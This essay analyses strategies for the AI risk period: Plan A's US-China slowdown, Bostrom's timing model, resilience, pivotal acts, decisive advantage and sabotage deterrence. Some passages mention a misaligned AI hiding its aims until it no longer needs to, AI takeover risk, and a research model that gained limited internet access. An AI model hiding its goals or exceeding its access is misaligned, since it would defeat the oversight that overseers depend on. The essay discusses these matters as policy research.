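An AI-empowered project might end the risk from fast takeoff but leave every other existential risk in place. Suppose the total risk is 20% per century and the project permanently removes the part from fast takeoff, leaving a risk of n per century. The gain is v(1/n − 1/0.2).

| Risk per century that remains | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7v | 1.7v |
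| 10% | 9v | 5v |
| 5% | 19v | 15v |
| 1% | 99v | 95v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 995v |

Halving existential risk from 20% to 10% per century adds only 5v, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% adds 900v, even though that removes less than one percentage point. If fast takeoff threatened only this century and other dangers continued at 10% per century, removing a 10-point takeoff risk would add just v, rather than 5v.

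Thorstad shows how much this can matter by adjusting an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. In one of their models, a $250 billion programme that reduced biological risks by 1% would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. They left out the chance that something else would kill everyone. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, which is close to the roughly $100 the best global health charities need to save a year of life.

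People often list nuclear war and engineered pandemics alongside AI to show how much danger humanity is in. These other risks weaken the case for a project that deals only with AI, because they make the people it saves more likely to die of something else.

The project's value therefore depends heavily on what it does with its AI after preventing a takeoff. If the AI Nanny described earlier only blocked forbidden training runs, n would stay the same. Using the AI against other dangers as well would lower n, and bringing n close to zero could be worth many times more than preventing the takeoff.

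## Is there a better aim than ending the risk period?

A group with powerful AI could pursue aims other than ending the risk period. It could try to slow AI development until institutions can keep up, make each project less dangerous and society harder to damage, or improve the future that follows if humanity survives. None of these aims requires stopping every dangerous project on Earth.

### Slowing the takeoff

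The most detailed proposal for slowing down is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo summarized the plan by saying that governments should gain time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible in case the agreement breaks down.

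The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains why China might accept. China's leaders have their own worries about uncontrolled AI, and an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing the race.

Neither country has to trust the other, because both can see where the chips are. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Customer records and electricity use would reveal most of the existing chips, about 98.5% by one estimate. Each country would then move these chips to data centres where the other can inspect them. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

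Companies in both countries keep training AI, but under a shared limit on its capabilities, which the two governments raise together. The companies publish their research methods, so companies elsewhere catch up. In the mid-2030s everyone stops at AI that matches the best human experts. For several years these systems work on the control problem inside heavily guarded data centres, while people and other AIs monitor them. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

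Daily life would not feel slow. By the mid-2030s the economy is roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work.

The paper opposes a much longer delay, mainly because of doubts that the agreement would last. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The missing 1.5% of chips could also support a secret project, which by the paper's calculation would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training runs might eventually fit on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

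### Would the deal hold?

Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. It also estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Together, these estimates imply only a 2.5–10% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it working until 2040.

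Semafor described the plan as "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as a way of holding China back, and better inspections can't settle that disagreement about who should be ahead.

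The plan also gives little detail on how the two countries would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a reader who likes the plan's openness, discusses an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would make its economy vulnerable to the other without better procedures. One of the plan's authors replied that even unstructured bargaining would improve on the present race, and invited better proposals.

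The critic also objects on privacy grounds that only 100,000 high-end chips' worth of computing would come with a guarantee that nobody will store users' queries, while up to 100 billion chips' worth could run without that guarantee. If nearly all work passes through AI, governments could watch nearly everything. The author answered that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives short of a complete shutdown, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it.

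Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan but wants people to develop it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he answers the political objections by saying that agreements often look impossible until a crisis changes what leaders will accept. This is true of some agreements, but it gives us no reason to raise the authors' own low estimate. A better defence is that parts of the plan would be useful by themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks verification and openness alone would achieve a good deal.

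### What if the deal breaks down?

A failed slowdown could be more dangerous than no slowdown. Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building data centres, so anyone who broke the agreement would have far more computing power than was available when the agreement began. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* projects that computing power will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By Plan A's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

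To deter cheating, each country under the plan puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If one side starts a secret intelligence explosion, the other destroys its computers.

Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out this threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter a country from enforcing the agreement, because the cheater would destroy its data centres in return. The enforcing country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the physical economy. If it hesitated for a few days, it might be too late.

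How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an uncontrolled explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster hardly changes the outcome. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, a failed Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite approach of limiting computing power and letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that better software can leak to secret projects, and that researchers may have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning they can't read. But governments could change their minds later, since building more data centres is easier than persuading people to destroy them.

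### The cost of waiting

Delay also means more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If aligned superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, many of those who die during a delay would otherwise have lived for centuries.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, but if it goes well, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average. Few people would take that gamble with their own lives, and Bostrom's later models are more cautious because they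 allow for people valuing the first extra decades more than the last ones.

Waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk quickly enough. In the basic timing model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ before launch and m₁ after it. The initial risk of catastrophe is p₀, and safety work reduces it continuously at a rate r (a different quantity from the returns to research effort). The best delay is

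t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The table applies Bostrom's formula with m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
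| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short delay is enough if it improves very quickly.

Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. If total catastrophe means everyone dies, the same model implies that a ten-year delay benefits existing people only if the risk without the plan is above about 33%. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on us under present conditions, which puts the risk well above that threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should reject the delay.

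The 33% threshold is probably too high, because it assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, at which 22% of people would die within ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in that time, or less than 8% of the world's population, because most people are still far from old age. Using this lower figure reduces the threshold to about 21%. Plan A would lower it further if expert-level AI cured major diseases during the 2030s.

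Counting future generations, which Bostrom sets aside in this paper, changes the calculation more. If the only aim is to avoid extinction, and other dangers add 0.1% risk a year, the same ten-year delay is worthwhile whenever the risk without it is above about 16%. Two people who both put the risk at 18% could therefore disagree about the delay only because they disagree about how much future people count.

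Bostrom favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years, since researchers learn most once they can study the real system. Plan A also pauses late, when AI reaches expert level, but for longer. Kokotajlo's reason for the longer pause is that a capable misaligned system could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Bostrom's short pause is enough if tests can reveal most of the dangerous flaws within months. Otherwise, researchers may need years to find better tests or start again with a different design.

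### The record of pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and error. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. These halts show that a leading developer can stop dangerous work for a short time when something has visibly gone wrong. They are weak evidence that it could stop for years, or before an incident, while its competitors carried on.

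In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision critics cited in a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. A promise that a company can withdraw by itself gives its rivals little reason to slow down. Bostrom thinks a leader using up its own lead is one of the safer kinds of pause, because it needs no enforcement and ends when somebody catches up. But he puts that lead at a few months, which limits how long the pause can last.

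The strongest call for a pause came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a November lecture in Toronto, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of the companies' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now". Speaking as a private citizen in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said more specifically that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the company that built it would find it too risky to slow down even if it saw its models going wrong.

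This pause would be easier to agree on than Plan A's, because it has a definite end condition and serves each company's interest in security. But Christiano does not seem to expect a general slowdown. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he expects AI itself to speed up progress. The year's record therefore supports planning for pauses of days or weeks, and perhaps a few months if one developer is clearly ahead. Nothing in it suggests that companies will hold back for a decade unless governments make them.

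### Making projects safer and society more resilient

Governments and companies could instead accept that projects will continue and try to make each one less likely to end in catastrophe. They could improve safety testing and security inside AI companies, and strengthen whatever a dangerous AI or its users might attack. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a programme of this kind that includes secure hardware, software mathematically proven correct, protection against pandemics, and reliable food supplies. IFP, an American think tank, also recommends investing in resilience to AI.

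The main argument for resilience is that it helps whether or not a fast takeoff is coming. Buterin is deeply uncertain whether AI will behave like a normal technology or become superintelligent around 2030. Plan A would be a serious mistake if AI turned out to be a normal technology, while better defences against pandemics would be useful in either case. They would also reduce the dangers that remain in a slow takeoff, such as misuse and war.

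Resilience can protect people from projects that ignore safety advice. Suppose one project in ten is careless, each careless project has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI, and half of those failures become existential catastrophes. The average risk per project is then 0.1 × 40% × 50%, or 2%. If stronger defences reduce the share of failures that become catastrophes from half to a tenth, the average risk falls to 0.4%, even if no careless project cooperates.

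These defences may fail against a far superhuman AI, the system that matters most. It could look for weaknesses the designers had overlooked, and would need to find only one. Mowshowitz agrees that Buterin's measures are worth taking but thinks they would not be enough if superintelligence arrived. Risk would also keep accumulating if projects continued indefinitely. At a 0.4% risk per project, the chance of survival falls to about 50% after 173 projects, compared with 35 projects at a 2% risk.

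Supporters can reply that resilience doesn't have to defeat a superintelligence to be useful. A secure data centre might contain a dangerous system that is still only as capable as human experts, giving its developers time to shut it down. Defences also improve as AI does, so the risk might fall quickly enough to keep the total risk finite. That would require defenders to get good AI before attackers and install new protections almost everywhere, which seems optimistic in a takeoff lasting four months but reasonable in one lasting ten years.

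Buterin also suggests that people who disagree about AI should agree beforehand on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinary pandemic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because developers have already passed several supposed warning lines with little reaction. The agreement would be more credible if it were written down and named an authority responsible for acting on it, though in a fast takeoff none of the agreed events might happen before it was too late.

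### Improving the future after survival

Survival alone doesn't make the future good. In the 2025 *Better Futures* essays, the philosopher William MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a typical future in which it survives has 10% of the value of the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect, and there would still be far more to gain from raising it further.

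MacAskill argues that a very good future may be a narrow target, because one serious moral mistake could waste most of its value. For example, a rich and peaceful civilization might create billions of digital minds that can suffer, and then treat those minds as property. Its citizens might be happy and see nothing wrong. Advanced AI could also make such mistakes last. Earlier rulers died and their successors often changed course, but an AI system can preserve a set of rules and enforce them for as long as it runs.

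Nobody today knows enough about ethics to choose a permanent set of values, so MacAskill wants to avoid early decisions that later generations couldn't reverse. In practice, this means preventing any small group from taking permanent control, putting expiry dates on important agreements, and leaving room for people with different values to argue and experiment.

The strongest objection to keeping options open is that some of those options are dangerous. If every country remains free to build whatever AI it likes, the risk period continues, and extinction would close off everything else. We also don't know how to make the distant future better, while preventing human extinction has an obvious benefit. The reply is that governments can forbid a few irreversible acts without deciding how everyone should live. It is also easier to recognize some bad arrangements, such as a dictatorship that nobody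 can remove, than to describe an ideal society. This reply is good for proposals that prevent lock-in but much weaker for attempts to promote a particular vision of the good life.

To test the argument on a hard case, suppose a project could end the risk period next year with a 95% chance of survival, but only by giving an AI permanent orders to protect its founders' values. The resulting future would be worth 20% of the best possible one. The alternative is ten more years of debate and shared control, which would lower the chance of survival to 80% but lead to a future worth 40% of the best on average.

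The quick route is worth 0.95 × 20%, or 19%, and the slower one 0.8 × 40%, or 32%. On these numbers the project should wait, even though waiting adds 15 percentage points of risk. The quick route becomes better only if the chance of surviving the delay is below 47.5%. But if ten years of open debate would not improve people's values, the slower route is worth only 16%, and the project should take the quick route. Debate could even make people's values worse.

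How a project ends the danger also matters. If an eighteenth-century empire had had such an AI, it might have prevented every existential war but also protected slavery forever. Locking in values that bad would itself be an existential catastrophe. A system that could only block dangerous training runs, under rules that later generations could change, might combine the 95% chance of survival with the better future, for a value of 38%. The difficulty is making sure that whoever controls the system doesn't give it more power.

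### When the aims agree and when they conflict

Slowing down helps end the risk period if somebody uses the extra time to make that end possible. Under Plan A, expert-level AIs use it to work on the control problem, and aligned AIs eventually prevent new catastrophes. The two aims conflict when a project needs its lead in order to end the risk period. Plan A deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, so if the deal failed in 2035, a formerly leading project would have many more capable rivals and little time to spare for safety. A project that expects the deal to fail therefore has a reason to oppose it, and that opposition makes failure more likely.

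Resilience seldom conflicts with ending the risk period. It gives a project more chances to recover from mistakes, and it still helps if the project never succeeds. The two compete mainly for resources, because computers and researchers working on vaccines can't also work on verifying treaties or solving the control problem. Resilience is the better immediate aim for a government with no realistic way to end the risk period, but it would be a poor substitute for a verified ban on dangerous projects if one were available.

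Aiming to improve the future and aiming to end the risk period lead to the same choices as long as people can later revise whatever ends the period. The aims conflict when the only fast way to end it gives somebody permanent authority. A project's leaders should then weigh the risk of waiting against the damage their own values might do if nobody could ever correct them. They are badly placed to judge that damage, so outsiders should have to approve anything irreversible. The project should agree to this with them while it still needs their cooperation.

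## Could a single project end the risk period, and at what cost?

To end the risk period, a project would have to stop every other dangerous AI project or make it safe, and then keep doing so for as long as anyone could start a new one. Keeping this up may be harder than achieving it at first. Suppose people still make twenty secret attempts a year to build dangerous AI after the project takes charge, and each attempt that escapes notice carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. If the project catches 99% of them, it misses one about every five years. That leaves a risk of 0.4% a year, or 33% over a century. To cut the risk to about 4% a century, the project would have to catch 99.9%.

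The project could try to end the risk period by force, for example by destroying other groups' computers. It could also seek consent by giving rivals inspection equipment they trust or safe methods they prefer. Force requires a larger advantage and makes more enemies, while consent depends on others agreeing in time.

### Pivotal acts

Researchers at MIRI and people influenced by them discuss this problem in terms of pivotal acts. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines one as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for an event that secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely.

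The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are disastrous, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Improving even odds of a red ace by a single percentage point would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't count as pivotal. The definition of "pivotal" is strict because people can argue that almost anything is relevant to human survival. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count, because neither would solve the control problem.

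One possible pivotal act that would hurt nobody is to have an AI restricted to a few tasks scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. One month would give them more than 800 years to work on the control problem. The best-known example, burning all GPUs (the chips that train most AI systems), is much more violent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, offered it as a deliberately frightening stand-in for whatever the real act would be.

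Burning the chips wouldn't be enough to end the risk period. In the discussion of Andrew Critch's *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), a commenter argued that every government would then treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. Another participant agreed that destroying chips would be pivotal only if something also stopped people from making more. The team would therefore have to defeat the world's armies or win over its governments, and then control AI indefinitely. The first commenter doubted that this would be easier than persuading governments to begin with.

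The project also faces a dilemma, because an AI capable enough to end the risk period may also be capable enough to be dangerous. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, that would stop other AI from destroying the world a year later, and that people couldn't already do without it. The dilemma is serious for a project that relies on force, since an AI able to disable every rival would be very dangerous if its developers had made a mistake. It's less serious for a project that works by consent, because AI at the level of human experts might design trustworthy inspection equipment in weeks. People could design it too, but they might need several years, which is too long in a fast takeoff.

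### The cost of planning one

Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AI could cause human extinction and that the world can't let careless projects carry on. But he rejects the conclusion that the first company to build safe, human-level AI should use it to shut down the others by force.

He argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. The company has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Some of them later leave and tell others about the plan. Other companies then fear for their property, and perhaps their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. Inside the company, people who disagree with the plan come under suspicion. If the team members gain a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, even if they aren't sure it's safe.

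Critch proposes involving outsiders early instead. A company will probably develop other startling abilities before it reaches human-level AI, and can show them to influential people who had thought them impossible. Those people can then help regulate the technology. He thinks that humanity should have ways to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to build them.

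The main reply compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Everyone knows what a plague is, and no huge industry depends on the research, yet governments had not banned it. The commenter thought a single group was many times more likely to carry out a pivotal act than the major governments were to do so together, even allowing for the hostility it would cause. About a year later, the commenter conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI development. Another participant doubted that a plan to use force would make the race much worse, because companies already had so many reasons to race.

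In his follow-up, Critch suggested that many institutions could reach the same result together, for example through a far more secure internet with a network of devices that would physically shut down rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. This is a good objection, because dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion. But dividing the work could make abuse harder, and rivals have less reason to attack a system they help to run.

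The dispute is partly about probabilities that nobody knows. One participant in the *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discussion gave a 2–5% chance that an act planned in this way would be the solution, while another thought that most of humanity's hope lay in such an act. Critch is more convincing about the harms of planning to use force than about how likely governments are to act in time. Still, a company can avoid most of those harms by giving up the plan, whereas it gets the benefits only if it wins the race, controls its AI and carries out the plan successfully.

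### How large a lead would it take?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage from AI. The lower level lets a state subdue its rivals in most conflicts but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact. The higher level, a strategic monopoly, overcomes nuclear deterrence and leaves rivals at the state's mercy. Only the higher level is clearly a decisive advantage in the sense used here. A project that worked by consent might not need either level of advantage.

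A lead in AI could also become decisive through the economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models a leading and a following group of countries. It gives the leading group a temporary advantage in technology, AI adoption and hardware, then examines whether the gaps between the groups close or widen once that advantage ends.

Let x be the gap in the quality of AI and z the gap in how much each side uses it, both measured in logarithms. If hardware is plentiful, a simplified version of the model is

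dx/dt = −ax + bz

dz/dt = cx − dz.

Here a and d measure how quickly the follower closes each gap by copying, investing and catching up. The leader learns from using AI, which b measures, and better AI leads to wider use, which c measures. As long as d is positive, the gaps grow if

b × c > a × d.

Suppose each gap would halve in five years on its own, so *a* and *d* are both 0.14. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, the leader's advantage fades. If they are both 0.15, the advantage grows, but so slowly that the gaps take about seventy years to double. An intelligence explosion makes *a* negative, because better AI then helps the leader improve its AI faster. The condition is then always true, and the gaps can grow very quickly.

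In the full model, the leader can also spend its extra income on computers, which lets it use more AI and learn more from using it. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers from wide ranges. After twenty years, the two sides were converging in about 21% of them. In another 28%, the gap was growing but still small, with the leader about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 51%, the leader was at least 100 times richer. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised this last share from 46% to 62% if investment responded quickly, and from 39% to 58% if it responded slowly.

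These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Its results about causes and timing are more useful. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the extreme outcomes, and even then the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. A project may need far less than a hundredfold gap, but a lead of a few months is clearly not enough by itself to produce a gap that large quickly.

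Sytsma also tested two strategies a follower could use once the leader was five times richer. One denied the leader chips and other supplies, which slowed both its research and its use of AI. The other tried to keep the leader's AI out of foreign markets. The table shows the share of extreme outcomes each strategy prevented.

| Follower's strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
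| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment in foreign markets | 1% | 19% |

Strong denial that began earlier prevented about 25% of the extreme outcomes that involved an intelligence explosion. Rivals who expect an explosion therefore have a reason to act while the leader is only slightly ahead, which is also when they are least certain that it's dangerous.

### How quickly could rivals catch up?

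Bostrom expects the leading developer to be only a few months ahead, which isn't much time for everything a project has to do. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and needs two months to test its AI, one month to design monitoring equipment and six months to install it around the world. It would finish three months after its lead ran out. If AI did the testing and design ten times faster, the company would still be about nine days late, because people would install the equipment at the old speed.

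Theft could shorten the lead further. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb four years after the United States. A finished AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb, because it is a computer file. If a rival stole the leader's newest model every three months, the leader could never get more than about three months ahead in software. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a spy could follow the work at most AI companies using only an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack.

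Rivals can't steal computing power as easily. Sytsma cites construction times of about 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. A country that stole the best model but had a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies of it. So a project with a large hardware advantage might keep a useful lead after a theft, while a company with slightly better algorithms probably wouldn't. Tight security helps, but it slows the work and deters some researchers, and moving everything to one guarded site makes the project easier to destroy.

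### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed state can resist pressure from a much stronger rival because it can threaten terrible retaliation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, gave the example of Russia, which the United States can't force to give way on matters Russia considers vital, even though the American economy is about fifteen times larger. If a nuclear power thought its AI programme was vital, no foreign project could safely order it to stop.

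An attacker could remove this protection in three ways: by destroying all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, by disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or by building missile defences that stop any retaliation.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the oceans are huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could add decoys and false noise. Mobile missile launchers are easier to find, since satellites already collect more images than people can examine, and AI is well suited to searching those images. But the defender can drive the launchers faster, cover roads with netting and build dummy vehicles, none of which takes advanced technology.

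The attacker also needs near-perfect results. If a country has 100 launchers and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each launcher. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody can test such an attack in advance, so a president would have to stake millions of lives on an AI system's prediction.

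Cyberattacks on command networks look more promising, because burying a bunker 700 metres underground doesn't protect its communications. But an attacker can't rehearse a cyberattack on the real target either.

The argument is weaker for a fast takeoff. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that much depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a country's deterrent could be vulnerable at times. The country might not know, because an AI that finds launchers in existing satellite images leaves no visible sign. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried than the Carnegie researchers and thinks a large lead in AI could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation. If a first strike did destroy a country's ability to retaliate, the war could be over within hours.

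The Carnegie researchers make a good case that a modest lead wouldn't defeat nuclear deterrence. They can't rule out inventions nobody has thought of, and a far superhuman AI would be the most likely source of them. But armies would still need time to build, test and learn to use whatever it invented. A project shouldn't rely on overcoming a nuclear deterrent within a few months, though rivals can't be sure it would fail.

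### Why a race for dominance may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in six steps that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence rests on assumptions that count against it.

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States know this and put their own survival first.
3. Rivals will therefore see a project that is close to success as a threat to their existence, and will steal its work or attack it.
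4. Such a large advantage would have to come from a very rapid jump in capability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system.
5. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.
6. A race is therefore likely to lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home, so well-informed states should prefer to hold back together.

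The third step creates a dilemma. If rivals can steal the project's work, they keep up with it and the race brings no advantage. If they can't, an attack becomes their best chance of stopping it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this dilemma and find a problem with each. Rivals might not realize how much superintelligence matters, but then the United States wouldn't need to race them. The project might stay secret, but the enormous amounts of electricity, chips and staff it needed would be hard to hide. Or rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety.

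The fourth step follows from the idea of a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would notice and could copy the leader or interfere. The leader could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for rivals to respond, and new control methods would be hardest to develop at that speed. Losing control would also be especially dangerous, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's army too.

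These dangers don't always make racing irrational. In an example from the paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which the United States considers just as bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it. But if building it also carried a 15% risk of an equally disastrous war, the government's total risk would be 23.5% and it should hold back.

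Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 10q points from holding back and 1 + q from racing. It should hold back if q is above about 11%, so it doesn't need much trust.

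This result depends heavily on how many points winning alone is worth. At 9 points, q would have to be above 50%. At more than 10, each state would want to race whatever the other did, and trust wouldn't help. People who favour a race generally think their own country would control its AI and use the advantage well. The argument will persuade them only if they also accept the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

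The fourth step is the weakest because, in Sytsma's model, a gradual advantage could become decisive without a sudden jump. Rivals would then have more time to respond, but they might never agree that the danger was serious enough to justify an attack.

The argument applies even to an AI-empowered project that only wants to end the risk period, because its rivals can't verify that it doesn't want to rule anyone. An AI that can find and disable every dangerous training run could probably disable other things too, and the project's leaders might change their minds or lose their jobs. To reassure rivals, the project would have to give them real power over how it uses the AI. Verified limits on everyone's development, as in Plan A, would also reduce their fear.

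### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers would sabotage any project that came close to dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks. A rival would have a reason to intervene because it would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or lost control of its AI.

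A rival can escalate its sabotage of a project in stages. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers then secretly damage its training runs, as the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would make it harder to bomb but would do little to stop insiders and hackers. Construction would take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

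A single rival could stop the project by sabotaging it. If three rivals each had an independent 50% chance of disabling it, the project would have only a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that this mutual threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is already the norm, and that governments should make it more stable. Governments could agree on which projects are unacceptable, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors check that ordinary AI services are harmless. AI inspectors might eventually do this without revealing company secrets.

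In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that this deterrence exists yet. It works only if every major power takes superintelligence seriously, expects its rivals to intervene and believes that intervention would succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is also harder to recognize than a nuclear bomb. A government could easily persuade itself that a rival's latest model wasn't the dangerous one, especially if the alternative was bombing a nuclear power.

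Mowshowitz also questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve, but it might achieve a lot against an AI-empowered project. A company with a four-month lead that lost six months to sabotage would be two months behind. But another developer would then be in front, and somebody would have to sabotage that one too. Each round would give the victims a reason to retaliate, hide their work and spend less time on safety.

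Better AI may catch human saboteurs and repair damaged code, as Mowshowitz suggests, but it could also find new ways to break into a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves don't expect the standoff to last for decades. The standoff may stop one country from openly seeking dominance for a while, but it's too fragile to end the risk period. The threat of sabotage also makes a purely national project much less likely to succeed, even a well-intentioned one.

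### Who would control the project?

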